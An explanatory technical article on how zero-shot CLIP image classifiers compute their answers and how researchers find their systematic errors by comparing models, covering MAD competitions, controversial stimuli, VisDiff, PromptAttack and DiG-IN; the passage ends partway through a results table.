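# Systematic errors of zero-shot CLIP classifiers: where they disagree with people and with other models

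## How does a zero-shot CLIP classifier reach its answer?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a method for training a computer to match pictures with text. OpenAI released the first CLIP models in January 2021. Each model has two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. They turn a picture or a piece of text into an embedding, which is a list of several hundred numbers. Training adjusts both encoders until a picture and its caption get similar embeddings. The model can then sort pictures into whatever categories someone types in, without training on labelled examples of those categories. A CLIP model used this way is called a zero-shot classifier.

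Zero-shot classifiers are convenient and often accurate, but they make some mistakes repeatedly. For example, they label a waffle as a waffle iron, or label an object with the word on a sticker attached to it. Researchers find such mistakes largely by comparing a model's answers with those of people or other models. The arithmetic behind an answer is fairly simple, and knowing it helps in interpreting these comparisons.

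### Training on captions

OpenAI collected 400 million images with their accompanying text from the internet, as Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. Training goes through these pairs in large batches. For a batch of N pairs, the encoders embed every image and every text, and the program rescales each embedding to length 1. It then computes the cosine similarity between each image and each text, a number that is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The result is a grid of N × N similarities, with the true pairs on the diagonal. Training lowers this loss:

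$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{t s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{t s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{t s_{ji}}}\right)$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of image i and text j. The first fraction is the probability of picking the right text for image i out of all N texts in the batch, and the second is the probability of picking the right image for text i. The loss is small when both probabilities are close to 1. "Contrastive" means only that the loss compares each true pair with all the false ones.

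The number $t$ is the logit scale, a multiplier learned during training along with the encoders. A logit is a score before it is converted into a probability. Cosines cannot exceed 1, so without a multiplier the right caption could not get a high probability in a large batch. Suppose an image in a batch of 32,000 pairs has cosine 1 with its own caption and 0 with every other. At a scale of 1, the right caption would get less than a hundredth of a percent of the probability. A large scale raises that share by magnifying the differences between cosines. OpenAI capped the scale at 100, and the CLIP models in use have a scale of about that value.

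The training loss treats every caption as unrelated to every image but its own. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) call this assumption "noisy and imperfect" in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*. If a batch holds two photos of beagles, each caption may fit both photos, but training still pushes each photo away from the other's caption. The loss also rewards anything in a picture that helps to find its caption, with no built-in preference for the shape of the main object over the kitchen around it or some lettering in the corner.

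### From a picture to a class name

Classification reuses the same machinery with a different set of texts. Someone first writes down the label set, the list of class names among which the classifier must choose. Each name goes into a prompt template, such as "a photo of a {name}", and the text encoder embeds the resulting sentence. The image encoder embeds the picture. The program takes the cosine similarity between the picture and each sentence, multiplies it by the logit scale, and applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into probabilities:

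$$p_k = \frac{e^{t s_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{t s_j}}$$

where $s_k$ is the picture's similarity to class k and C is the number of classes. The class with the largest $p_k$ is the answer. The recipe has hardly changed since 2021: *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) gives the same formula, with a temperature τ in place of the scale (τ = 1/t, so a scale of 100 is a temperature of 0.01).

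An invented example shows how the numbers behave. Suppose a photo of a waffle has a cosine of 0.28 with "a photo of a waffle iron", 0.25 with "a photo of a waffle" and 0.24 with "a photo of a pancake". Multiplied by 100, these become 28, 25 and 24. The softmax then gives the waffle iron about 94%, the waffle just under 5% and the pancake just under 2%. A gap of 0.03 between two cosines has turned into near-certainty, and in this case for the wrong answer. At a scale of 10 the same cosines would give the waffle iron 41%, and at a scale of 1 the three classes would be almost level. The 94% therefore owes a great deal to a multiplier that training tuned for telling one caption from tens of thousands of others. (Whether such percentages deserve any trust is a question for measurement.)

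The softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores. If all three cosines were 0.2 lower, at 0.08, 0.05 and 0.04, the waffle iron would still get 94%. The probabilities also always add up to 100% over the label set. Given a photo of a giraffe, the same classifier will divide the 100% among waffle irons, waffles and pancakes, because "none of these" is not on the list. A name can therefore get a high percentage without fitting the image, as long as it fits better than the other names.

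The answer also depends on which other names are on the list. Adding a fourth name with a cosine of 0.31 to the waffle example lowers the probability of "waffle iron" from 94% to under 5%, even though the picture and its similarity to "waffle iron" haven't changed.

Class names are put into a template because the captions in the training data are mostly phrases and sentences, which makes a bare class name an unusual input for the text encoder. Radford and colleagues found that "a photo of a {name}" raised accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test of image classification, by 1.3 percentage points over the bare name. They gained another 3.5 points by averaging over 80 templates. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how to do this. The class name is put into every template, the resulting texts are embedded, and the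 mean of their embeddings is rescaled to length 1 and used as the embedding of the class. The averaging happens once per class, so it adds no computation to classifying each picture. However, templates don't resolve which sense of a word like "crane" the user had in mind, and wording is itself a source of errors.

A supervised classifier learns from labelled images of the classes it predicts. Like a zero-shot classifier, it often ends by comparing the image's embedding with one vector per class and applying a softmax. Training adjusts these class vectors to put the labelled images on the right side of each boundary. If the classifier keeps labelling waffles as waffle irons, the loss rises and training shifts the boundary. In a zero-shot classifier, the text encoder produces the class vectors from the class names alone, so no labelled images are used to correct a misplaced boundary.

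### The main models and their scores

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, from dog breeds to kitchen equipment, with about 1.28 million labelled training images and a validation set of 50 images per class. Unlike a supervised classifier, a zero-shot classifier does not learn from the training images before it is tested on the 50,000 validation images. Its accuracy is the share of validation images for which its top answer matches the label. OpenAI's best CLIP model reached 76.2%, compared with about 12% for the best earlier attempt at zero-shot classification on ImageNet.

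OpenAI never published CLIP's training data, so LAION, a group that builds open datasets, assembled a public collection of image-text pairs. Cherti and colleagues used up to 2.3 billion English pairs from it to train a family of models called OpenCLIP, keeping OpenAI's architecture and nearly matching its training recipe. At the "L/14" size, OpenAI's model scored 75.5% on ImageNet and OpenCLIP 75.2%. Yet when the task was to find the right picture for a caption in the COCO dataset, with five guesses allowed, OpenCLIP succeeded 71.1% of the time and OpenAI's model 61.1%, so the two had evidently learned different things. They also improve differently with size. According to the curves that Cherti and colleagues fitted, ten times the computing power cuts the ImageNet error of OpenAI's models by about 31% and that of OpenCLIP by about 22%, while OpenCLIP gains more on caption search. Cherti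 and colleagues suspect that the training data causes these differences, and their tests of batch size, the other main difference, support this.

SigLIP, from Google DeepMind, changes the loss. Instead of making captions compete within a batch, Zhai and colleagues treat every image-text pair as a separate yes-or-no question. The probability of a match is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(t s + b)}}$$

with a learned scale $t$ and a learned bias $b$. The bias is there because "no" is nearly always right: a batch of 32,000 pairs contains 32,000 matches and about a billion mismatches. Training starts with a scale of 10 and a bias of −10, so that even a cosine of 1 gets only 50% at first. In principle this repairs one weakness of the softmax, since a SigLIP model can give every name on the list a low score. But someone who uses it as a classifier usually takes the highest score anyway, and then the giraffe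 is a pancake again.

Newer encoders mostly combine more data, better filtering and additional training tasks. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) added captioning and the reconstruction of masked image patches to the SigLIP loss. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) kept the plain CLIP loss, trained for much longer, and finished with 22 million videos with machine-written captions. The figures below for DFN, CoCa and Perception Encoder come from Bolya and colleagues' April 2025 comparison, and those for both SigLIP generations come from Tschannen and colleagues.

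| Model (largest version) | Images or pairs in training | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 400 million | 76.2% |
| OpenCLIP on LAION-2B | 2.3 billion | 78.0% |
| SigLIP | 10 billion | 83.2% |
| DFN | 5 billion | 84.3% |
| SigLIP 2 | 10 billion | 85.0% |
| Perception Encoder | 5.4 billion | 85.4% |
| CoCa (not public) | 4.8 billion | 86.3% |

"Zero-shot" applies only loosely to some models in this table. CoCa was trained partly on a private Google dataset that, according to Bolya and colleagues, is "likely tuned for ImageNet". A filter trained on ImageNet selected DFN's training data, as Tschannen and colleagues note. These models' scores are still useful, but they are weaker evidence of how the models would do on a label set nobody had prepared for.

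Work on these encoders has continued. *Meta CLIP 2*, a 2025 recipe for training on web data from around the world, improved on its English-only counterpart by 0.8 points on ImageNet. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) replaces the usual CLIP text encoder, which is small and accepts at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), with the language model LLaMA-1b. Image encoders of this kind also serve as components of language models that accept pictures. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks image encoders in that role, not by zero-shot accuracy, and its list includes many versions of Meta CLIP 2 and its predecessor.

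An accuracy of 85.4% leaves about 7,300 wrong answers on the 50,000 validation images. That figure also applies to only one label set. Perception Encoder gets 88.2% on the 113 ImageNet-overlapping classes of ObjectNet, a collection of pictures of household objects in unusual positions and places. It gets 79.0% when the test includes all 313 ObjectNet classes and their pictures. It gets 41.1% on the plant and animal species of iNaturalist.

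### What counts as a mistake

Those 7,300 answers are wrong in different ways, and only some of them reveal much about the model.

A systematic error is a mistake that recurs across a describable group of natural images. The description must let readers find new images on which to check the claim, as "photos in which only part of the object is visible" does, so a list of file numbers is not enough. In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 other ImageNet models on validation images labelled for pose, size, colour and other factors. They tested whether each model did better or worse on each group than its overall accuracy would predict. CLIP models held up better than the others on six of ten such factors, but worse on partial views and unusual poses. Those weaknesses therefore can't be explained only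 by the images being harder for all models.

Chance slips have no such pattern. Suppose a photo of a pancake has a cosine similarity of 0.251 with "waffle" and 0.250 with "pancake", while the model labels similar pancake photos correctly. The model gives the same answer every time it is run on this file, but the margin is so small that a slightly different crop could change the answer, and the error doesn't help predict how the model will label the next pancake. Telling a slip from a systematic error takes more pictures that fit the same description, because a single wrong answer looks the same in either case.

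An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image's pixels computed to cause a mistake. The original CLIP models take in 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or about 150,000 numbers. An attacker can calculate how each number affects the image's similarity to a wrong name, then change them all slightly to increase that similarity. A photo of a dog may then be classified as "teapot" while looking unchanged to a person. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) is part of a separate literature on such attacks. They are a serious security problem, but they don't arise in ordinary photos, so they fall outside the definition of a systematic error.

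Sometimes the model's answer is correct, or at least defensible, and the label is at fault. A photo of a desk with a laptop and a mug on it could reasonably be labeled "desk", "laptop" or "mug", but only one counts as correct in ImageNet. ReaL, a later re-annotation of the validation images, allows several correct answers per image. The largest SigLIP 2 model scores 85.0% against the original labels and 88.5% against ReaL. These scores suggest that nearly a quarter of its apparent errors are due to the original labels.

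## How can disagreement between two models reveal errors?

A few lines of code can count a classifier's mistakes on ImageNet because the images come with labels. Most pictures have no labels, so finding out how a classifier does on a million new photos means paying people to look at them, which hardly anyone can afford.

A second model helps people choose which photos to check. If one classifier labels a photo of a single vehicle "minivan" and another labels it "snowplow", at least one of them is wrong. This follows before anyone has looked at the photo, and Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) point out in *Controversial stimuli* that it holds however one defines correctness. When both classifiers answer "minivan", they may both be right or both be wrong. People can therefore label only the photos on which the models disagree.

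Labeling only the photos on which two classifiers disagree saves a lot of work. If each classifier is right on 95% of photos, someone who labels 100 random photos will find about ten mistakes, five by each classifier. Labeling 100 photos on which they disagree will reveal at least 100 mistakes, because at least one classifier is wrong about each photo.

Disagreement between two models shows that at least one is wrong only if their answers can't both be correct. If a photo shows guacamole in a mortar, "guacamole" and "mortar" are both correct. Two labels may also differ only in how specific they are, like "dog" and "beagle". Such overlaps are a particular problem for zero-shot classifiers because users can put any names into the label set. People still have to check whether the two answers conflict.

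### The MAD competition

In *I Am Going MAD*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) used this argument to design the Maximum Discrepancy (MAD) competition between classifiers. They adapted it from a 2008 method for comparing models of human perception. The competition is designed to find the photos a classifier is most likely to get wrong, rather than to estimate how often it is right.

Wang and colleagues began by downloading 168,000 unlabelled photos from Flickr for 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, leaving out rare and abstract classes. They took only photos uploaded after 2013 to avoid overlap with ImageNet. They then ran eleven classifiers on every photo. CLIP did not exist yet, so all were supervised ImageNet classifiers, with validation accuracies from 73.3% to 85.4%.

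Two classifiers can disagree on far more photos than anyone could check, so the disputes need ranking. Labelling a chihuahua as another breed of dog is a smaller mistake than labelling it a watermelon. Wang and colleagues measured the difference with WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from general to specific. The distance between two labels a and b is the sum of the weights along the shortest path P between them:

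$$d(a,b)=\sum_{e\in P} w(e), \qquad w(e)\propto 2^{-l}$$

Here $l$ is the depth of the upper end of link e, so the weight halves with every level down. A path that goes up to very general terms therefore gives a much larger distance than one that stays among birds. The distance between "drake" and "American coot", two water birds, is 0.0037, while the distance between "fountain" and "church" is 0.0859, about 23 times as large.

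A confidence filter then drops every photo on which either classifier gives its answer a probability below 0.8. A low-confidence mistake probably lies near a boundary between classes and reveals little about the classifier. The filter also helps with photos that belong to none of the 1,000 classes, like the giraffe given to the waffle classifier, because only a confident answer to such a photo counts as a serious failure.

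A zero-shot CLIP classifier has a large logit scale, so it would pass this filter even if its top class led its only serious rival by just 0.014 in cosine similarity. A contest that includes CLIP models probably needs its own threshold.

For each pair of classifiers, the contest keeps the k remaining photos with the largest distances. Wang and colleagues set k to 30 and allowed at most three photos with the same predicted label, so that a single kind of confusion could not fill the list. Their eleven classifiers formed 55 pairs, which gave 1,650 photos to label.

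Choosing the right name out of 1,000 is hard for people, so the annotators instead answered a separate yes-or-no question for each of the two classifiers, about whether the photo contained the object it had named. The annotators were five graduate students in computer vision, and the majority answer was used.

Exactly one classifier was right on 53.5% of the photos, so each of these photos shows a clear error by the other. Both were right on 32.9%, as with the guacamole and the mortar, and both were wrong in different ways on the remaining 13.6%. The annotators did not record what those last photos showed, so these photos show errors by both classifiers but hardly help to rank them.

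Let $a_{ij}$ be the accuracy of classifier i on the photos chosen to compare it with classifier j. The ratio $b_{ij}=a_{ij}/a_{ji}$ measures how far i beats j. If i is right on 60% of those photos and j on 40%, the ratio is 1.5. To rank the classifiers, Wang and colleagues put all the ratios in a matrix and used its principal eigenvector as the scores, which gives a classifier more credit for beating a strong classifier than a weak one.

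The resulting order mostly matched the order by ImageNet accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.89, but there were exceptions. VGG16BN and ResNet34 have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, at 73.36% and 73.31%, but they ranked ninth and eleventh. ResNet101 ranked tenth, although it is four points more accurate than either on ImageNet. PNASNet-5-Large dropped from third to seventh. The order was fairly stable for k above 15, but this is a mild test because the larger sets of photos contain all the smaller ones.

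The photos that models disagree on are more useful than the ranking for finding systematic errors. Some classifiers confidently answered "snorkel" for underwater scenes, "basketball" for basketball courts and "toaster" for toasted bread, when the named object wasn't in the picture. Each of these mistakes is a good candidate for a systematic error.

### What the labelling costs

With m models there are m(m−1)/2 pairs, so people label at most

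$$\frac{m(m-1)}{2}\,k$$

images. Four models and k = 50 need at most 6 × 50 = 300 images, and fewer if two pairs happen to select the same one. The size of the pool does not appear in the formula. A larger pool takes more computing time, but the labelling bill stays the same and the search has more chances to find an extreme dispute.

The number of images to label grows with the number of models, because each pair of models needs its own set. Twenty models form 190 pairs, which need up to 9,500 images at k = 50. Adding a model to an existing contest takes less labeling, since the old labels remain valid. Wang and colleagues would have needed 330 more photos to add a twelfth classifier.

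Researchers in other fields have also used the method. *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (2024) selects the instructions that best separate two language models and asks people which response is better. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared ten reward models, which score the answers of language models during training. They took the ten most disputed cases from each of the 45 pairs, 450 in all, and the resulting ranking differed considerably from that of a standard benchmark. However, they used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, as the judge. This is cheaper than hiring people, but a judge that shares a bias with one of the reward models will count that model's biased choices as correct.

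*Human-Corrected Labels Learning* (2025) uses this idea to prepare training data. Several models, such as CLIP and Qwen, label the images, and people correct labels on which the models differ. As in MAD, this leaves people fewer images to check, but they miss any wrong label on which the models agree.

### Building images that split two models

A search through a pool finds only what the pool contains. Golan and colleagues built the disputed images themselves and called them controversial stimuli. For an image x that model A should assign to class a and model B to class b, they defined this score:

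$$c(x)=\min\{\,p_A(a|x),\;1-p_A(b|x),\;p_B(b|x),\;1-p_B(a|x)\,\}$$

The score is high only if all four terms are high, which happens when A classifies the image as a and not b, while B classifies it as b and not a. The procedure starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise the score. Golan and colleagues kept images that scored at least 0.75. Unlike the usual adversarial perturbation, the change has no size limit, and there is no need to assume that the correct label stays the same, because people judge the finished image.

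In the first experiment, 30 people rated 100 ordinary handwritten digits and 720 images built to make nine digit classifiers disagree. In the second, 60 people rated images built to make seven classifiers of small photos disagree. Images built to make two ordinary classifiers disagree usually looked meaningless to people, even when one model confidently classified the image as a 3 and the other as a 7, so these images are evidence against both models. The models that best predicted the human ratings overall had learned what images of each class look like, as well as how to tell the classes apart.

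The model that did best in the digit experiment predicted people's judgments of normal test digits less well than the ordinary classifiers did. The best model on images that models disagree about may therefore not be the best choice for everyday images.

The method is also hard to scale. Ten classes give 90 ordered pairs of target classes for every pair of models, but 1,000 classes give 999,000. Golan and colleagues suggest sampling the pairs. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) did roughly this with eight ImageNet classes and four classifiers trained to resist adversarial perturbations. The researchers searched among the outputs of an image generator instead of adjusting pixels, so their 1,008 images all contained something like an object. Ten of the sixty participants judged each image by choosing between the names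 that the two models had given it.

The people mostly agreed with one another: the majority of the others predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The four models matched people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of the trials. These figures had to average about 50%, because whichever name a person picks, one of the two models has given it and the other hasn't. The informative result is that no model won. In a simulation in which people's choices followed one model's probabilities, that model scored 85.5% to 87.9% on the same images. (Experiments that generate images of maximal disagreement for CLIP itself need a separate account.)

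### Putting the difference into words

Someone still has to work out what a few hundred disputed images have in common. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced VisDiff, which automates part of that job. It takes two sets of images and looks for descriptions that fit the first set better than the second. One program writes captions for 20 images from each set, and the language model GPT-4 uses the captions to propose differences. A CLIP model then compares each proposal with all the images and ranks the proposals by how well they separate the sets. On 50 hard test pairs with known answers, such as people practising yoga and people meditating in the mountains, the top description was right 61% of the time, and one of the top five was right 80% of the time.

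Dunlap and colleagues compared a zero-shot CLIP classifier with a supervised ResNet-50 using VisDiff, which describes how two sets of images differ. The classifiers had similar ImageNet accuracies, 72% for CLIP and 75% for ResNet. The first set held images that CLIP got right and ResNet got wrong, from the 100 classes where CLIP had the largest lead, and the second set held the rest. The top descriptions of the first set included close-ups of everyday objects, brands and product labels, and people interacting with objects. In the class "tobacco shop", CLIP was right on 96% of the images and ResNet on 50%, and the description was a sign hanging from the side of a building.

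These are descriptions of ResNet's errors. To look for CLIP's errors, one would fill the first set with the images that only ResNet classified correctly. Even then, the ranking step would be a problem because it relies on CLIP. If CLIP gives two visibly different kinds of image nearly the same embedding, the ranker can't separate them, and the correct description will end up low on the list.

A description also needs to be checked with another tool. When VisDiff linked the errors of two ResNets to the presence of people, Dunlap and colleagues ran a person detector over ImageNet images. ResNet-50 was right on 67.2% of images with people and 70.0% of images without, and ResNet-101 on 68.8% and 72.3%. Accuracy was lower on images with people, as expected, but the description alone could not have shown that the difference was modest.

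### Testing the search with planted errors

Jan Hendrik Metzen, a researcher at Bosch, complained to ICCV Daily (2023), the newsletter of a computer vision conference, that in earlier work it was easy to show a few errors a search had found but hard to know how many it had missed. To address this, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) planted errors in a classifier in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* and tested whether their search, PromptAttack, could find them.

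PromptAttack searches generated images instead of a pool of photos. A person lists attributes such as colour, background and type of car, and an image generator draws pictures for combinations of them. The classifier under test labels the pictures, and PromptAttack ranks the combinations by how little probability the classifier gives the right class. This method can test combinations too rare to appear in a collection of photos.

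It is easy to plant errors in a zero-shot classifier because its classes are just texts. Metzen and colleagues used CLIP to build one that chose between "car" and "truck". To make it fail on red sedans in forests, for example, they added the texts "An image of a red car", "An image of a car with forest background" and "An image of a sedan". They used the lowest of the picture's similarities to these three texts as the score of a hidden third class, and added that class's probability to the probability of "truck".

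Suppose, with invented numbers, that a picture has a cosine of 0.26 with "car" and 0.20 with "truck", and that its lowest similarity to the three added texts is 0.27. At a scale of 100, the hidden class gets 73% and "car" 27%, so the classifier answers "truck". If the same car stands in a city, its similarity to the forest text might be only 0.19. The hidden class then gets almost nothing, and the classifier answers "car". Because the hidden class uses the lowest of the three similarities, a picture has to fit all three texts to trigger the error.

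Metzen and colleagues planted errors for 20 of 100 possible attribute combinations, one at a time. With at least 16 generated pictures per combination, PromptAttack ranked the planted combination at or close to the top. The result depended heavily on the image generator. An older version of Stable Diffusion did much better than two newer ones, apparently because it followed the descriptions more faithfully. The test somewhat favours the search, since every planted error was a combination of attributes already on the list. An error that depends on the layout of a scene would be hard to express in such descriptions.

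PromptAttack found that ordinary ImageNet classifiers can mistake a small orange minivan for a snowplow when it is seen from the rear in front of a snowy forest. VGG16 labelled 25% of these generated pictures "snowplow", and ConvNeXt-B only 1%. Comparing the two models also helped to check the pictures themselves. A generator sometimes draws the wrong object, and then a classifier that rejects the requested name is right. Because ConvNeXt-B labelled nearly all the same pictures correctly, Metzen and colleagues concluded that they did show minivans.

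They then found 16 real photos that fit the description. VGG16 labelled eight of them "snowplow", and ConvNeXt-B labelled six. These numbers are rough with only 16 photos, but six out of 16 is far more than 1%. The generated pictures had correctly revealed the problem but led to a large underestimate of its size for ConvNeXt-B.

### Shared errors and error rates

When two models give the same wrong answer, comparing them does not reveal the error. Wang and colleagues report in a footnote that VGG16BN and ResNet34 make the same wrong prediction on 3,149 of the 7,500 images (42%) in ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photos known to fool classifiers. The share would be much smaller on ordinary photos. A MAD contest between these two models could not select any of the 3,149 images, because it only selects images on which the models disagree. A larger pool would not help, because it would only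 contain more such shared errors.

Comparing more models can still miss errors that they all share. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) presents six cases in which three separately trained vision-language models confidently give the same wrong answer while largely ignoring the picture. The cases were picked for this property, so they show that it happens but not how often.

A reference model closely related to the tested model will share many of its errors, and comparing the two will not reveal those. A very weak reference will disagree often, but mostly because of its own mistakes, so Wang and colleagues assume that all the models they compare are reasonably good. For a CLIP model, a better reference is an accurate model trained differently, such as a supervised classifier or DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. A statistic called error consistency measures how much two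 models' errors overlap.

Disputed images are also a poor basis for estimating how often a model fails. The MAD search is designed to pick images that two models confidently assign to distant classes. Two mushroom species, one edible and one poisonous, are close together in WordNet, so the search may miss a dangerous confusion between them. A model's score also depends on which models the search compared. Reznik and colleagues' four classifiers matched people's choices nearly 50% of the time on images built to make them disagree with a rival, but 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on images built for other pairs. Likewise, the lowest-ranked reward model in Luo and colleagues' contest agreed with the judge on 24.9% of its disputed cases, but this doesn't mean it is wrong three times out of four in normal use.

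Estimating an error rate takes random samples, including some from the images on which the models agree. If q is the share of images in dispute, the tested model's error rate is

$$E = q\,e_d + (1-q)\,e_a$$

where $e_d$ is its error rate on randomly chosen disputed images and $e_a$ its error rate on randomly chosen agreed ones. Suppose two models disagree on 10% of photos and the tested model is wrong on half of those. That contributes 5 percentage points. If it is also wrong on 4% of the agreed photos, these contribute another 3.6 points, and the total is 8.6%. Someone who labelled every disputed photo and none of the others would have missed over 40% of the model's errors.

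## Which errors appear when images are generated to make the models disagree?

The images that Golan and colleagues generated to make two ordinary digit classifiers disagree usually looked meaningless to people, so they are weak evidence about how a model treats photos. In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) ran a similar search but got realistic images, because they adjusted an image generator's inputs instead of the pixels. When they compared a zero-shot CLIP classifier with a supervised one, CLIP mistook waffles for waffle irons and stone bridges for steel ones.

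The name is short for "Diffusion Guidance for Investigating Networks". The paper appeared at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2024.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

DiG-IN uses Stable Diffusion to generate images from text prompts. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, called a latent. An encoder network produces the latent from an image, and a decoder network turns it back into an image.

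A further network, the denoiser, learns to recognise noise. During training, the program takes the latent $z_0$ of a real image and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\alpha_t$ is close to 1 when t is small and close to 0 at the last step T, where almost nothing of the image remains. The denoiser receives the mixture and predicts the noise in it.

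Generation runs the other way. The program starts from pure noise $z_T$ and asks the denoiser for its prediction $\hat\epsilon$. Subtracting this noise gives a rough guess at the clean latent:

$$\hat z_0=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

The program then mixes slightly less noise back in and repeats the procedure:

$$z_{t-1}=\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat z_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat\epsilon$$

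The early guesses are blurry, but they improve as the noise shrinks. After the last step, the decoder turns $z_0$ into a picture.

The prompt enters through a CLIP text encoder, which turns it into a set of numbers C, the conditioning. At each step the denoiser makes one prediction with C and one with the encoding of an empty text, the null text ∅. The program then exaggerates the difference between them:

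$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon(z_t,C)+w\,\big(\epsilon(z_t,C)-\epsilon(z_t,\varnothing)\big)$$

A larger w makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. DiG-IN uses w = 3.

This way of generating pictures is called DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models). Older samplers added fresh random noise at every step, so the same inputs gave a different picture each time. DDIM draws random numbers only for the starting latent, so the same latent and texts always produce the same picture.

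The process is therefore one formula from inputs to picture, and every operation has a derivative. Adding a classifier extends the formula from the picture to a probability for "waffle iron". The program can then work backwards through the classifier, the decoder and all the denoising steps to calculate how a small change in each input would affect that probability. These derivatives form the gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the inputs.

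Storing every intermediate result for this calculation would take more memory than a graphics card has, so the program stores only some of them and recomputes the rest as needed. This takes longer, but the gradient stays exact.

### What the search adjusts

DiG-IN uses 25 denoising steps, each with its own copy of the conditioning and the null text. Together with the starting latent, that makes 51 sets of numbers to adjust. Each conditioning starts as the encoding of "a photograph of a {name}", and each null text as the encoding of an empty text. The step size for the texts is 100 times as large as for the latent, so the search mostly changes what the picture shows and changes the starting noise only a little.

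DiG-IN's adjusted conditioning doesn't have to match any English sentence, so DiG-IN can in principle generate a group of images that nobody has thought of or could easily describe. PromptAttack, the search by Metzen and colleagues, could only combine attributes that a person had listed beforehand.

For a tested model f, a reference model g and a target class y, the search looks for the picture x with the largest value of

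$$p_f(y|x)-p_g(y|x)$$

The value is 1 when f gives y a probability of 1 and g gives it a probability of 0. It is 0 when both models give y the same probability. Golan and colleagues' score also required the other model to predict a particular rival class. Here g can predict any class except y, so a person still has to look at the picture to see which model is wrong.

The search generates a complete picture at each of its 15 optimisation steps. Excluding the gradient computation, one result takes 750 runs of the denoiser (15 × 25 × 2), compared with 50 for an ordinary picture.

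During the search, the program runs the classifiers on 16 random crops of the picture, with a little noise added to each, and averages the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a change raises $p_f$ from 0.20 to 0.90 on the full picture but only to 0.25 on average over the noisy crops. It then counts as a gain of only 0.05. This favors changes to the object itself, which survive cropping and noise, over changes that depend on exact pixel values.

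### What happens without a generator

It would be simpler to adjust the pixels directly, as Salman, Shams and colleagues (2024) do in *Intriguing Differences Between Zero-Shot and Systematic Evaluations of Vision-Language Transformer Models*. They tested ImageBind, which uses image and text encoders from OpenCLIP, as a zero-shot classifier on 13,394 photos from ten ImageNet classes. It got all but 83 right, an accuracy of 99.38%.

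They then took each photo $x_0$ and looked for a pixel change $\Delta x$ that would give it the embedding of a typical image $x_{tg}$ from another class. With F for the image encoder, they minimised

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert F(x_0+\Delta x)-F(x_{tg})\rVert^2$$

This formula does not limit the size of the change, yet people could not see the changes. The procedure succeeded for every photo and each of the nine other classes, 120,546 times in all. The model could classify a photo of a parachute as a tench (a fish), a church or a chain saw, while people still saw the same parachute. Salman and colleagues report a "systematic" accuracy of 0%.

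The 0% comes from images that were altered until the model got them wrong, so any attack that always works would produce the same figure. "Systematic" here means that the test covered every photo and every wrong class. The errors come from adversarial perturbations, so they aren't systematic errors.

A little random noise can also undo these errors. Salman and colleagues added noise 100 times to one unaltered photo from each class, and the model still classified every noisy copy correctly at a standard deviation of 0.3. Altered parachutes kept their wrong label at 0.02, but at 0.03 most went back to "parachute". Altered images can therefore be detected by adding noise and checking whether the label changes. At standard deviations from 0.04 to 0.3, this test separated altered from unaltered images without a mistake.

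The same fragility helps explain why noisy crops are useful in DiG-IN. The generator is the stronger safeguard, since it was trained on ordinary images and doesn't easily produce such patterns. Other researchers even use diffusion models to remove adversarial perturbations from images. A generated picture may still contain them, so an error needs to be confirmed on real photos.

### Four misread class names

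The CLIP model was a ViT-B-16 from the OpenCLIP family, trained on LAION-2B, and it chose among the 1,000 ImageNet class names. The reference model was ConvNeXt-B, a supervised ImageNet classifier. Augustin and colleagues show two generated images and two real ones for each of four classes. They found the real images by searching LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion image-text pairs, for content similar to the generated images. Each cell of the table gives CLIP's probability for the target class, followed by ConvNeXt-B's.

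| Target class | What the generated pictures show | Generated pictures | Search text for real images | Real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waffle iron | waffles | 1.00 / 0.01 and 1.00 / 0.00 | "an image of a waffle" | 1.00 / 0.18 and 1.00 / 0.02 |
| steel arch bridge | stone arch bridges | 1.00 / 0.00 and 1.00 / 0.00 | "an image of an arch bridge" | 0.98 / 0.00 and 0.99 / 0.00 |
| wooden spoon | spoons on wooden tables | 0.98 / 0.00 and 0.92 / 0.04 | "an image of a spoon on a wooden table" | 0.94 / 0.00 and 0.99 / 0.07 |
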